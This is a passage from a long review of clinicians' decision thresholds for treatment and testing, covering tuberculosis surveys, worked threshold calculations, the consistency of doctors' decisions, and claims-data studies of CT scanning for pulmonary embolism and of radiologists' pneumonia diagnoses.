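### Rating the two errors

*Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions of smear-negative pulmonary tuberculosis* (2009), a larger study, surveyed 81 clinicians in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda. The researchers compared each clinician's overall weighting of two errors, missing a case and treating needlessly, with weights calculated from the same clinician's itemised estimates. The median clinician rated a missed case 2.0 times as bad as a needless treatment, which gives a rated threshold of 33%. The clinicians' itemised estimates gave a ratio of 64 and a calculated threshold of 1.5%. With probabilities from the literature, the ratio was 30 and the threshold 3.2%.

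In this study, three quarters of the clinicians had an overall ratio of 4 or less, which gives a rated threshold of at least 20%. Three quarters had an itemised ratio of 25 or more, which gives a calculated threshold below 4%. At least half of the clinicians must be in both groups, so their rated thresholds were at least five times their own calculated ones. Experience explained only 3% of the variation in how accurately clinicians weighed the errors.

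The calculated ratios are uncertain. In a conference version of the survey, *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions in pulmonary tuberculosis*, Moreira, Bisig and colleagues (2007) reported the same 81 participants and the same overall ratio of 2.0, but calculated ratios of about 97 from both the clinicians' own probabilities and the literature. In the journal version, the literature ratio was more than two thirds lower, which raised the threshold from 1% to 3.2%. That change would matter a great deal for a treatment guideline, but both thresholds are far below the rated threshold of 33%.

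In 2012, Sreeramareddy and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the questionnaire to interview 242 physicians face to face in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The physicians had a median age of 28 and three years of experience, and none had formal training in decision-making. They rated each error on a ten-point scale, with median ratings of 9 for a missed case and 3 for a needless treatment. They also estimated how often untreated tuberculosis kills or disables, how often the drugs do so, and how bad each kind of disability is. The table gives the resulting thresholds, and those for each country are converted from the published ratios.

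| | Rated | Calculated from own estimates | The same, with regret | Calculated with published probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (77) | 11% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Pakistan (84) | 33% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Bangladesh (81) | 42% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| All | 25% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

In each country the rated threshold was at least six times the one calculated from the physicians' own estimates. By the same reasoning about quartiles, at least half of the physicians had a rated threshold of 16.7% or more and a calculated threshold of 8.3% or less.

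The differences between the rows are probably weak evidence about the three countries, because the Indian and Pakistani groups were each drawn from a single location, and the Pakistani physicians had a median of one year's experience, compared with nine years in Bangladesh.

Only the Rwandan participants, whose threshold was 52.5%, named a probability at which they would treat. The South Asian physicians rated two errors, and the researchers used those ratings to calculate a threshold of 25%, which the physicians may never have considered. De Rooij and colleagues nonetheless list both figures in one table row as "intuitive" thresholds, and conclude that most physicians say they would not treat below a probability of 20–50%. Because the two methods differ, the direct evidence that *stated* thresholds conflict with people's own estimates comes from 28 people, while the evidence about *rated*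 thresholds comes from more than 300.

### The calculation, step by step

Sreeramareddy and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to redo their calculation. They measured harm on a scale where certain death counts as 100, so a 1% chance of death counts as 1. Nonfatal illness counts as its probability times a weight between 0 (no worse than full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The median physician gave a weight of 0.25 to illness caused by tuberculosis and 0.6 to illness caused by the drugs.

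In the published data, untreated tuberculosis kills 55% of patients and leaves another 19% ill. The drugs kill 0.09% and make 5.8% ill. So:

missed case = 55 + 19 × 0.25 ≈ 60

needless treatment = 0.09 + 5.8 × 0.6 ≈ 3.6

threshold = 3.6 / (3.6 + 60) ≈ 5.6%

This literature threshold depends partly on the physicians, who supplied the weights of 0.25 and 0.6. The last column of the table therefore varies by country, although the published probabilities are the same for everyone. The median Indian physician gave drug-induced illness a weight of 0.8, which raises the harm of needless treatment to 4.7.

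Now take the physicians' own median probabilities. They thought that untreated tuberculosis kills 65% of patients and leaves 20% ill, and that the drugs kill 0.7% and leave 1.5% ill:

missed case = 65 + 20 × 0.25 = 70

needless treatment = 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.6

threshold = 1.6 / (1.6 + 70) ≈ 2.2%

Sreeramareddy and colleagues report 5.9% and 2.9% instead of 5.6% and 2.2% because they calculated a ratio for each physician and then took the median of the ratios, which generally differs from the ratio of the medians. Suppose three physicians weight a missed case at 50, 70 and 80, and a needless treatment at 2, 1 and 10. The median weights are 70 and 2, a ratio of 35, which gives a threshold of 2.8%. The physicians' individual ratios are 25, 70 and 8, with a median of 25, which gives a threshold of 3.8%. The discrepancy is larger for the physicians' own estimates because their estimates of the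 drugs' dangers varied much more than those in the published studies.

The inconsistency would matter if physicians acted on their ratings. If 100 patients each had a 15% probability of tuberculosis, a physician with a threshold of 25% would treat none of them. By the median estimates, leaving the 15 ill patients untreated would do as much harm as 10 or 11 deaths, while treating the 85 healthy ones would do as much harm as 1.4 deaths.

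The calculation makes the thresholds somewhat too low. B in the formula should be the net benefit of treatment, but Sreeramareddy and colleagues counted the whole harm of untreated tuberculosis, as if treatment saved every ill patient and harmed none of them. Treatment succeeded in about 90% of new cases in the three countries. If the other 10% all died, and ill patients suffered side effects as often as healthy ones, B would fall from 60 to about 46 and the literature threshold would rise to 7%.

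The published death rates are for lung tuberculosis in general, so they may also be too high for these patients, whose smear-negative disease may be less deadly. If only 20% of untreated patients died, the threshold would be about 13%, still half the rated one. The threshold calculated from the physicians' own estimates doesn't use the published rates, so this problem doesn't affect it.

### Regret

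Sreeramareddy and colleagues also tested whether regret could reconcile the numbers. They told the physicians to count a natural death as 1 and asked how much worse a death would be if a medical decision had led to it. The median answers were 4 for a death caused by wrongly withholding treatment, 3 for a death from unnecessary treatment, and 1 for a death from justified treatment.

These answers can only widen the gap. They multiply the deaths on one side by 4 and those on the other by 3, which makes a missed case look worse still by comparison. A ratio of 33 becomes roughly 33 × 4/3 = 44. The reported figure was 48, and the threshold fell from 2.9% to 2.0%. (The formula printed in the article applies regret to illness instead of deaths, which would give a missed case a weight of about 85. The reported weight of 252 fits the description in the text, where regret applies to deaths.)

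De Rooij and colleagues nevertheless cite this study, along with the survey of 81 clinicians, as a sign that clinicians consider it more harmful to commit an error than to omit a treatment. They rely on the comparison between unjustified and justified deaths from treatment. But the South Asian physicians considered a death from withheld treatment worse than a death from needless treatment. In Rwanda, adding regret and cost together did raise the threshold. The South Asian study left out cost because patients there received the drugs for free, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

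### What the physicians got wrong

The physicians' one large factual error was to put the risk of dying from tuberculosis drugs at 0.7%, about eight times the published 0.09%. According to Sreeramareddy and colleagues, the clinicians in the earlier four-country survey had overestimated it about tenfold. A doctor who overestimates a drug's danger should want to be surer before prescribing it, so this error could help explain a high threshold.

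But the physicians' higher estimate of deaths from the drugs does far too little to explain a threshold of 25%. In the published data, deaths contribute only 0.09 of the 3.6 points of harm from needless treatment, and illness contributes the rest. Replacing 0.09 with the physicians' 0.7 raises the literature threshold from 5.6% to 6.5%. To reach 25% this way, the median physician would have to believe that the drugs kill about 22% of the people who take them, some 30 times her own estimate.

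Her error about the death rate also cannot explain why her own answers conflict. If she learned the true rate and changed nothing else, the threshold calculated from her estimates would fall from 2.2% to 1.4%, even further from her rated threshold.

The other possible errors partly offset one another. The physicians thought that the drugs leave 1.5% of patients ill, against 5.8% in the literature. This underestimate outweighs their overestimate of deaths, so their own estimates give a lower threshold than the published data do. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, though, since the physicians separately estimated that 10% of patients have some side effect. The physicians also judged illness from the drugs to be more than twice as bad as illness from tuberculosis. Sreeramareddy and colleagues suspect that some physicians misunderstood this question or let regret influence their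 answers. If both kinds of illness had a weight of 0.25, the literature threshold would be 2.5%, close to the Rwandan 2.7%.

### How much of the gap comes from the rating scale?

The ten-point scale is a more likely explanation than any factual error. A physician who rates a missed case at the maximum of 10 and a needless treatment at 1 gets a threshold of 9%. To express the ratio of 33 to 1 that her itemised estimates imply, she would have to rate needless treatment at 0.3, with a missed case still at 10. Sreeramareddy and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and say that participants could go above 10, but at least three quarters of the ratings for a missed case were 10 or lower.

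The ceiling could account for most of the gap in India. The median ratings there were 9 for a missed case and 1 for needless treatment, which is close to the most extreme answer the scale allows, so the rated threshold of 11% may only mean that physicians considered a missed case far worse. The ceiling can't account for the results in Pakistan and Bangladesh, where the median ratings of needless treatment were 5 and 4.5, and physicians could have rated it much lower. It also doesn't apply to the 52.5% from Rwanda, because participants there answered with a probability and could have said 10% or 3%.

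Some ratings are hard to take seriously. Six of the 81 Bangladeshi physicians rated the harm of missing a case of tuberculosis at zero.

### Is tuberculosis a special case?

Few comparable studies of other diseases exist, and none found for this report repeats the full comparison. Many researchers have shown that doctors' thresholds differ from those calculated with published data, as the glaucoma specialists' thresholds did in Boland and Lehmann's study. But this difference may only mean that the doctors and the analysts weighed the harms differently.

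The same difficulty affects an older study of hormone replacement therapy, when doctors weighed its protection from osteoporosis (brittle bones) against a possible risk of cancer. Elstein, Holzman and colleagues (1992), in *Hormonal Replacement Therapy*, had 21 resident physicians think aloud over 12 short cases that combined three levels of cancer risk with two levels of osteoporosis risk. The residents varied substantially in their willingness to prescribe. This variation doesn't by itself show that any of them were inconsistent, because they may have feared cancer to different degrees.

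Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, came closer. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, vignettes about pulmonary embolism and acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. The participants rated how much they would regret each error, and the researchers checked whether their choices fitted a threshold based on these ratings or one calculated from published benefits and harms. The threshold based on ratings fitted slightly better (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.23), though chance could explain the difference. This is some evidence that the ratings capture something that matters to doctors' decisions. But the researchers supplied the benefits and harms, so the study can't show whether the physicians' thresholds fitted their own beliefs about them. The study also tested the thresholds only coarsely,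 because the probability of embolism was 50% in every embolism vignette, and a doctor with a threshold of 5% should make the same choice as one with a threshold of 45%.

Jacobs and colleagues found the opposite gap for both COVID-19 and drug-resistant tuberculosis. When their students divided points among the harms of isolating or not isolating a possible COVID-19 patient, the resulting threshold was 43%, considerably higher than the one inferred from vignettes. So listing harms one by one doesn't in itself produce a low threshold. Unlike the students, the researchers in the earlier tuberculosis studies explicitly multiplied each harm by its probability, so a death that happened to fewer than one patient in a hundred counted for very little.

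So almost all the evidence that clinicians' thresholds conflict with their own stated harms and benefits comes from closely related studies of tuberculosis. Juan Moreira and Jef Van den Ende co-wrote all three comparisons, and the South Asian questionnaire was a lightly edited copy of the four-country survey's. If the questions misled people in one country, they probably did so in the others.

In addition, the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis is close to zero, so careless answers are much more likely to fall above it than below. Sreeramareddy and colleagues note that their findings might not apply to a less effective treatment with worse side effects. If a treatment's calculated threshold were 80%, vague or middling answers would fall below it, and doctors would seem too eager to treat. A study of such a treatment could show whether clinicians are reluctant to treat or just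 tend to give answers near the middle of the scale.

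## Does a clinician's threshold change with the patient, the question or the day?

A doctor may have good reason to treat one patient at a 30% probability of disease and another only at 60%, because the second patient may be less ill and better able to wait. The two thresholds may also differ because a researcher asked about the patients in different ways. If the doctor answers the same question about the same patient differently on another occasion, she is inconsistent. These possibilities matter for the tuberculosis studies because a threshold can contradict a clinician's other beliefs only if it is reasonably stable.

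### How ill is the patient?

Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017), in *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*, gave clinicians in South Africa six online scenarios about patients with HIV. They varied the probability of tuberculosis at random, as Ebell had done in his vignettes, and received 165 replies. From the clinicians' choices they inferred these treatment thresholds:

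| | Stable patient | Unstable patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient, tuberculosis in the lungs or elsewhere outside the brain | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Outpatient, tuberculosis in the lungs | 74.5% | 29.1% |
| Possible tuberculous meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain) | 51.4% | 0% |

A threshold of 79.6% for a stable inpatient implies that treating someone needlessly is almost four times as bad as withholding treatment from someone with tuberculosis. A threshold of 3.4% for an unstable inpatient implies that withholding treatment is 28 times as bad as giving it needlessly. The relative weight of the two errors therefore differs more than a hundredfold between the two patients, for the same disease.

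The direction of the shift makes sense because withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more, as Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. They add that the threshold for a single patient should change as she improves or deteriorates. Severity justifies a low threshold only if treatment helps, because B in Pauker and Kassirer's formula is the difference that treatment makes. Nearly everyone with untreated tuberculous meningitis dies, compared with about 60% of treated patients who also have HIV, so treatment may save around 40 in 100.

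The high thresholds for stable patients are harder to judge. A clinician who doesn't treat a stable patient right away usually plans to watch and wait, and can start the drugs next week if the patient gets worse. Waiting then risks only the harm of a short delay, which makes B small. This might also explain part of the gap in the earlier tuberculosis studies, if the clinicians pictured a patient who could come back while the researchers counted the full harm of never treating. Boyles and his co-authors inferred thresholds from choices, which can't show on their own whether 79.6% fits the clinicians' view of the harms.

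The 0% threshold for the unstable meningitis patient probably means that over half of the clinicians treated even at the lowest probabilities they saw, so the fitted curve never fell to the halfway mark. The threshold can't literally be 0%, because that would mean the drugs do no harm at all.

The 2023 review by de Rooij and colleagues misprints the test-treatment threshold for the stable meningitis patient as 0.7%, alongside a treatment threshold of 51.4% and a test threshold of 2.2%. A doctor following these numbers would treat without testing at a probability of 5%, yet would refuse to treat at 50% if she had no test. In their abstract, Boyles and colleagues give the test-treatment thresholds only as a range, from 0% to 97%. The other rows of the review's table fit a test with a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of 98%, which would put the correct figure at about 90%. The test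 in question, Xpert, is less sensitive in spinal fluid. With the 71% sensitivity that Boyles and colleagues cite for it in their 2020 article, the threshold would be about 78%.

### When a test means a visit

The burden of testing can also be a good reason for a threshold to change. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, American primary care clinicians read about a 35-year-old woman who had called a day after falling ill. They could advise her to rest at home, ask her to come in later that day, or prescribe treatment over the phone. Their test threshold was 24% and their test-treatment threshold was 63%. Ebell's American doctors, whose vignettes described an office visit with a rapid test available, had thresholds of about 5% and 55%. The researchers think the test threshold was higher in the telehealth study because getting more information required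 a separate visit.

According to the formulas, this explanation works for the test threshold but not for the test-treatment threshold. A more burdensome test should raise the first and lower the second, but here the second rose slightly. Doctors may learn more from a visit than from a rapid test, or they may be reluctant to prescribe for someone they haven't examined. Either would raise the test-treatment threshold.

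The two studies also measured probability differently. The telehealth researchers based these thresholds on the clinicians' own estimates, 56% of which were above the calculated risk. Ebell and his colleagues used the probabilities built into the vignettes. If their doctors also overestimated small risks, a patient with a calculated risk of 5% may have seemed to them to have a risk of 10% or 15%, which would make the real difference between the two groups smaller than 19 points.

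The telehealth study also measured the same clinicians' thresholds twice. The clinicians made a decision, learned the patient's calculated risk and the result of a home test, and then decided again. They changed 52% of their decisions, but the group's thresholds hardly moved (from 24% to 26% and from 63% to 59%), as should happen when new information changes only the probability of disease.

It is weaker evidence about individuals, whose thresholds could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Even when the probability stayed within the same one of the three regions set by the group's thresholds, clinicians changed 31% of their decisions. Some of these changes may have been consistent with a fixed personal threshold. A clinician with a test-treatment threshold of 40% should change her decision when the probability rises from 30% to 50%, although both numbers lie between the group's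 two thresholds.

### A hundred points to share

Jacobs and colleagues asked students to divide 100 points among the harms of two errors, and the resulting thresholds varied even when the patient was the same. They ran the exercise with seven groups, some in a classroom and some online. Four groups considered a tuberculosis patient whose infection might be resistant to the standard drugs. Two considered whether to move an HIV patient to more expensive second-line drugs because the first ones might be failing, and one considered whether to isolate a person who might have COVID-19. The fourth column of the table shows the threshold each group would have produced if it had given every harm the same number of points, calculated from the length of the group's list.

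| Decision (number of people) | Harms of acting needlessly | Harms of failing to act | Threshold with equal points | Threshold from points | Threshold from vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant tuberculosis, classroom (19) | 9 | 5 | 64% | 51% | 36% |
| Resistant tuberculosis, classroom (19) | 5 | 3 | 63% | 50% | – |
| Resistant tuberculosis, online (8) | 7 | 4 | 64% | 61%, then 52% | 36% (both online groups) |
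| Resistant tuberculosis, online (9) | 7 | 4 | 64% | 53% | 36% (both online groups) |
| HIV, classroom (12) | 4 | 7 | 36% | 24% | – |
| HIV, online (13) | 7 | 6 | 54% | 46%, then 42% | – |
| COVID-19, classroom (15) | 5 | 3 | 63% | 43% | 24% |

The two HIV groups worked on the same scenario, set in a poor country in the early 2000s. The first group's threshold implies that failing to switch drugs is about three times as bad as switching needlessly, while the second group's implies that it is only slightly worse. A patient with a 35% chance of treatment failure would get the new drugs under the first threshold but not the second. The confidence intervals for the two thresholds, 20–29% and 42–50%, don't overlap.

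The length of the lists may have affected the thresholds. The group with the 24% threshold was the only one of the seven to list more harms of failing to act than of acting needlessly. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that a facilitator who had suggested further harms of switching would have raised that group's threshold. Or the group may have begun by worrying more about delay and therefore thought of more ways it could do harm. Nobody assigned the lists at random, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Every threshold is below the one that equal points would give, so the participants clearly did more than spread their points evenly.

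Reconsidering the harms can also change a threshold. One online group weighed the harms of treating for resistant tuberculosis, then weighed them again in the same session, and its threshold fell from 61% to 52%. The second figure is close to those of the other groups, whose results nobody knew at the time, so repeating the exercise may have improved the answer. But five of the seven groups weighed the harms only once.

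The vignettes produced lower thresholds than the points did, both for tuberculosis and for COVID-19. The students may have thought resistance more likely than did the four tuberculosis experts who had agreed on its probability in each vignette. That would make the students' thresholds look too low, even if they weighed the errors the same way with a patient described to them as without one. A few participants' wish to act had no obvious relation to the probability.

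Whenever the facilitators asked, the participants said they would accept their group's threshold as policy. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that some may have agreed to please. Even sincere agreement within a group is poor evidence that its threshold is right, because the two HIV groups set thresholds so far apart.

### The same doctor and the same case

Researchers can test whether a doctor is consistent by showing her the same cases twice, some weeks apart and in a different order. Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, note that such studies are informative but rare, partly because they may show a doctor that she is inconsistent.

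Their example is thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter into the brain's arteries to remove the clot causing a stroke. The researchers chose 41 real patients. About a third were clearly suitable according to earlier trials, a third clearly unsuitable, and a third in between. In 7 of the 41 cases, at least 5 of 20 clinicians reversed their own decision when they saw the case again.

Other researchers report self-agreement as a kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

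kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability*, a study of a tool for detecting tears in the arteries of the neck, five raters decided twice whether to refer the patient in each of 40 cases. The share of decisions they repeated ranged from 75% (kappa 0.46) for the least consistent rater to 98% (kappa 0.93) for the most consistent. The lowest kappa is well below 75% agreement because kappa corrects for chance, and someone who referred the same proportion of patients at random would have repeated about 54% of decisions.

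Surgeons' decisions about broken bones seem no steadier. In *A computed tomography based survey study investigating the agreement of the therapeutic strategy for fragility fractures of the pelvis*, raters from six hospitals looked at scans of pelvic fractures in three rounds and chose each time whether to operate. The overall kappa for raters' agreement with themselves was 0.58 among experienced raters and 0.51 among inexperienced ones. At these values, a rater who operates on half of the patients would change the decision between two readings for about one patient in five if experienced, and one in four if inexperienced.

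These results show that doctors' decisions are inconsistent, but not necessarily that their thresholds are unstable. The thrombectomy patients had definitely had strokes and the fractures were visible on the scans, so the doctors were unsure about whether treatment would help, not about the probability of disease. A doctor may also reverse a decision because she reads a scan differently the second time, even though the probability at which she would act hasn't changed.

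The neck artery study hints that this happens. Each rater also used the tool to score every case from 0 to 4. For three of the five raters, the kappa for the score was identical to the kappa for the referral decision, as if their referrals changed only when their reading of the signs did. The other two were more consistent in their referrals than in their scores.

Measuring a doctor's consistency from her ordinary work is harder still, because no patient comes in twice with everything unchanged. Benani, Meneton and colleagues (2026), in *How to measure intra-physician variability in clinical decision-making?*, define inconsistency as the probability that a physician decides differently for two patients who look comparable on the recorded data. They found no validated way to measure it, so they tested eight methods on simulated physicians whose true consistency they knew. When the physicians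 fell into clearly separate groups, all eight methods ranked them well by consistency (rank correlations above 0.89, where 1 is perfect). When consistency varied smoothly from one physician to the next, as it presumably does in life, the correlations fell to 0.62–0.68 for the better methods and 0.28–0.35 for the worse ones. In real records, two patients with the same data may also have looked quite different to the doctor.

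### Thresholds that vary at random

The usual formula gives a doctor a single threshold, so it can't describe one who decides differently on different days. *Stochastic Thresholds* (Hartz, McKinney and colleagues, 1986) replaces that single number with a probability distribution. The model gives the chance that a given probability of disease exceeds the doctor's threshold. *Measures of the Value of a Diagnostic Test Derived from Stochastic Thresholds* (Hartz and Centor, 1986) uses the same idea to value a test by how much its result would change the doctor's chance of treating.

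Suppose a doctor's threshold varies around 30% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She treats a patient at 30% half of the time, a patient at 20% about 16% of the time, and a patient at 10% about 2% of the time. If q is her chance of treating, and her decisions on two days are independent, the chance that they differ is

2q(1 − q).

The chance that the doctor contradicts herself is 50% for the patient at 30%, 27% for the patient at 20% and about 4% for the patient at 10%. So a doctor with a variable threshold should contradict herself often in borderline cases and rarely elsewhere.

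The thrombectomy decisions have roughly this pattern, with many reversals in a few cases. If a quarter of clinicians reverse themselves on a case, and all of them are equally unsure, each has about a 15% or an 85% chance of choosing thrombectomy each time. But a fixed threshold would produce the same pattern if the doctor's reading of the case varied from day to day. To distinguish a changing threshold from a changing reading, a researcher would have to ask for the doctor's probability and her decision both times.

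Hartz and colleagues meant their distribution to describe either one unsure physician or a group of physicians with different thresholds. The curve that Plasencia fitted to treadmill test diagnoses has the same ambiguity.

### Is there a threshold to find?

Jacobs and colleagues doubt that a clinician has a single true threshold, and a sceptic could go much further. Perhaps a clinician has no threshold until a researcher asks for one, and the number she gives is then a product of the list of harms, the rating scale and the people in the room. Researchers who use vignettes avoid this problem by asking only for decisions, but those decisions may reproduce a guideline she has learned. Jacobs and colleagues note that anyone who knows how accurate the relevant signs and tests are can calculate a guideline's threshold without asking any clinicians. They conclude that vignettes are useful only if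 researchers tell participants to answer as if there were no guidelines. If the sceptic is right, the studies that found inconsistent thresholds compared two numbers that the researchers' own methods had produced.

The sceptic is right to distrust exact levels. The same scenario yielded 24% in one group and 46% in another, so nobody should treat either figure as the threshold for switching HIV drugs, or base a policy on the difference between 36% and 50%.

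Even if the objection is right, clinicians still disagree with each other, because their decisions differ as well as their thresholds. The 60 French neurologists who judged the 41 stroke patients chose thrombectomy for anywhere from 30% to 90% of them. Inconsistency within each person can't account for a spread that wide. If all 60 had the same tendencies and differed only by chance, the gap between the lowest and the highest would typically have been less than 40 percentage points, rather than 60. A guideline that they all followed can't account for it either, since it would have made their decisions more alike.

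The finding that clinicians have lower thresholds for sicker patients also holds up, at least in direction. Boyles and colleagues used one method for all six scenarios, so a change of method can't have produced the difference. The clinicians may have learned from guidelines to treat unstable patients early, but if so, the guidelines move the threshold in the direction that is correct under the formula.

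The contradictions in the tuberculosis studies are harder to explain. The Rwandan participants' stated threshold of 52.5% and their calculated threshold of 11.9% imply relative weights for the two errors that differ about eightfold. The largest difference that Jacobs and colleagues found between groups or methods for one decision is a little under threefold, which is some reason to think the Rwandan gap is more than ordinary instability. But Jacobs and colleagues didn't compare stated thresholds with calculated ones, and that choice of method might matter more than the ones they tested. The sceptic can still deny that either Rwandan number was the participants' real threshold. Even so, the two numbers lead to opposite decisions about the many patients whose probability of tuberculosis falls between them.

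Whether vignettes reveal anything beyond guidelines depends partly on how closely doctors' answers match what they do in practice. *Clinical vignette-based surveys* argues that vignettes measure the quality of treatment decisions better than reviews of medical records do. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because a doctor who recites the guideline on paper would score well on quality.

Better evidence comes from *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, in which obstetricians answered vignettes based on real emergencies. Their answers agreed closely with the documented care in 72% of the cases they had managed themselves, but in only 42% of the cases colleagues had managed. If the answers had reflected only a shared guideline, the two figures should have been about the same. But some obstetricians may have remembered their own patients. In 5 of the 17 cases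 where an obstetrician's answer didn't match her own past care, she had removed the patient's womb immediately in real life but chose to delay the operation when answering the vignette.

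## What do treatment and testing records show?

Medical records, unlike vignettes, show what doctors did with real patients. But a record rarely includes the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease, and the share of patients she treats reveals little about her threshold.

Suppose that missing an illness is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, so that the treatment threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Two doctors use this threshold, and each sees 100 patients, of whom 20 are ill. Doctor A, a good diagnostician, picks out 30 patients who each have a 60% probability of illness and puts the other 70 at about 3%, so she treats 30. Doctor B can't tell the patients apart, so she gives each a 20% probability and treats all 100. If missing an illness were only three times as bad, the threshold would be 25%, and A would still treat 30 while B would treat nobody.

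Other doctors might treat more patients than A for several reasons. One may work in a clinic where more people are ill. Another may overrate the importance of a cough, and so put the risk of illness for A's 70 low-risk patients at 20%. A third may have a lower threshold, such as 2%. Treatment rates alone can't distinguish between these doctors. Three research teams have tried to do so by also looking at test results or at what happened to the patients later.

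### Scans for clots in the lungs

In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues studied when American emergency doctors order a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism. They used claims for 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. The doctors scanned 3.8% of these patients. The researchers counted a scan as positive if it led to a hospital stay with a diagnosis of embolism, and 6.9% of scans did. The tenth of doctors who scanned least did so for 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most for 8.2%.

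Doctors who scanned more often had a smaller share of positive scans. Lower thresholds would produce this pattern, because a doctor who scans more of the same group of patients has to include people at lower risk. If these doctors had scanned more only because their patients were sicker, a larger share of their scans should have found clots.

Abaluck and colleagues estimated each doctor's threshold from the patients she was barely willing to scan. If she scans everyone with at least a 3% chance of a positive result, about 3% of the scans of these borderline patients will be positive. The researchers predicted each patient's chance of being scanned from age, sex, race, medical history and the doctor's own habits, and treated the tenth of scanned patients with the lowest predicted chance as borderline. Many doctors had no such patients, so the researchers estimated those doctors' thresholds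 from the results of their other scans.

Doctors' average threshold for ordering a scan was a 5.6% chance of a positive result, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points after correcting for statistical noise. In a simulation where every doctor had a threshold of 5.6%, the relationship mostly reversed, and doctors who scanned more often found clots in a larger share of their scans. So in this model, differences in threshold explain why doctors who scan more often find fewer clots per scan.

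Abaluck and colleagues assume that the scan detects 83% of clots and gives a false alarm in 4% of patients without one. A patient whose probability of a clot is p then has a 0.04 + 0.79p chance of a positive scan, so the average threshold, a 5.6% chance of a positive scan, corresponds to a 2% probability of a clot. When the family doctors in Colorado were asked at what probability they would rule out an embolism, their answers averaged about 5% after Ludemann and Miller corrected the confused ones.

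The researchers also calculated when a scan is worth its costs. They valued treating a real clot at $25,000, based on a 2.5% lower risk of death and a value of $1 million per life. Treatment costs $4,500 in money and medical risk, and a scan costs $300. In the notation of the threshold formulas, B is $20,500, H is $4,500 and the test's burden T is $300:

test threshold = (0.04 × 4,500 + 300) / (0.04 × 4,500 + 0.83 × 20,500) ≈ 2.8%

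This corresponds to a 6.2% chance of a positive scan. By this standard, 84% of the doctors scanned too readily. The average threshold of 5.6% is close to 6.2% only because a few doctors have very high thresholds. Under the skewed distribution that Abaluck and colleagues assumed, the median doctor's threshold is about 4.5%, which corresponds to only a 0.6% chance of a clot.

The 84% figure depends heavily on the false alarm rate, for which the researchers knew of only one source. 67% of doctors would be scanning too readily if the rate were 3%, and only 10% would be if it were zero. The finding that doctors differ doesn't depend on this calculation.

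### Scanning the wrong patients

Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors also misjudged which patients were at risk. If doctors weighed a risk factor correctly, patients with more positive scans should generally also be scanned more often. For several groups, the raw figures suggest otherwise:

| Patients | Scanned | Positive among those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital within the past 30 days | 4.7% | 19.8% |
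| Not in hospital within the past 30 days | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| No chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Black | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Not black | 3.9% | 6.8% |

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is a lasting lung condition that, like a clot, causes breathlessness, and doctors seem to have reacted to that symptom. They gave too little weight to a recent hospital stay, which the emergency doctor may not have known about. Given all recorded risk factors, the doctors' choices implied that they misjudged the chance of a positive scan by an average of 2.3 percentage points, which is large compared with the average threshold of 5.6%.

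Doctors who seem to misjudge a risk may instead be applying a different threshold to a particular kind of patient. They might scan someone with a lung condition more readily because they think a clot would do that person more harm. Claims data can't rule this out, but Abaluck and colleagues found no obvious reason of this kind for most of the conditions. They also found that doctors scanned the younger patients in the sample too rarely, although these patients had more years of life to gain.

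The estimated thresholds are ambiguous in the same way as those of Boland and Lehmann's glaucoma specialists, because a doctor who overestimates every patient's risk will seem to have a low threshold.

The method also assumes that all doctors learn the same amount from information missing from the claims, such as how ill a patient looks. Doctor B treats more patients than A and finds illness in a smaller share of them. That would look like a lower threshold, but she is only worse at diagnosis. Abaluck and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the model in which doctors could differ in how much they learned from such information, and the thresholds were about as spread out as before.

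### Radiologists and pneumonia

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) focuses on differences in skill among radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in the US veterans' health system. The data covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist should have received about the same share of patients with pneumonia. The researchers counted a case as missed if the radiologist found no pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it soon afterwards.

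Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and 50 patients in each set have pneumonia. One diagnoses 80 patients and misses 10 cases, so 40 of her diagnoses are correct and 40 are false positives. Her colleague diagnoses 110 and misses 20, so 30 are correct and 80 are false positives. If the colleague were equally skilled but had a lower threshold, she would have more false positives and fewer missed cases. She has more of both, so she must be less accurate.

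Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their diagnoses and, according to SIEPR, nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Differences in how radiologists weigh missed cases against false diagnoses could still explain a considerable share of the variation in diagnoses, but much less than diagnosis rates alone would suggest.

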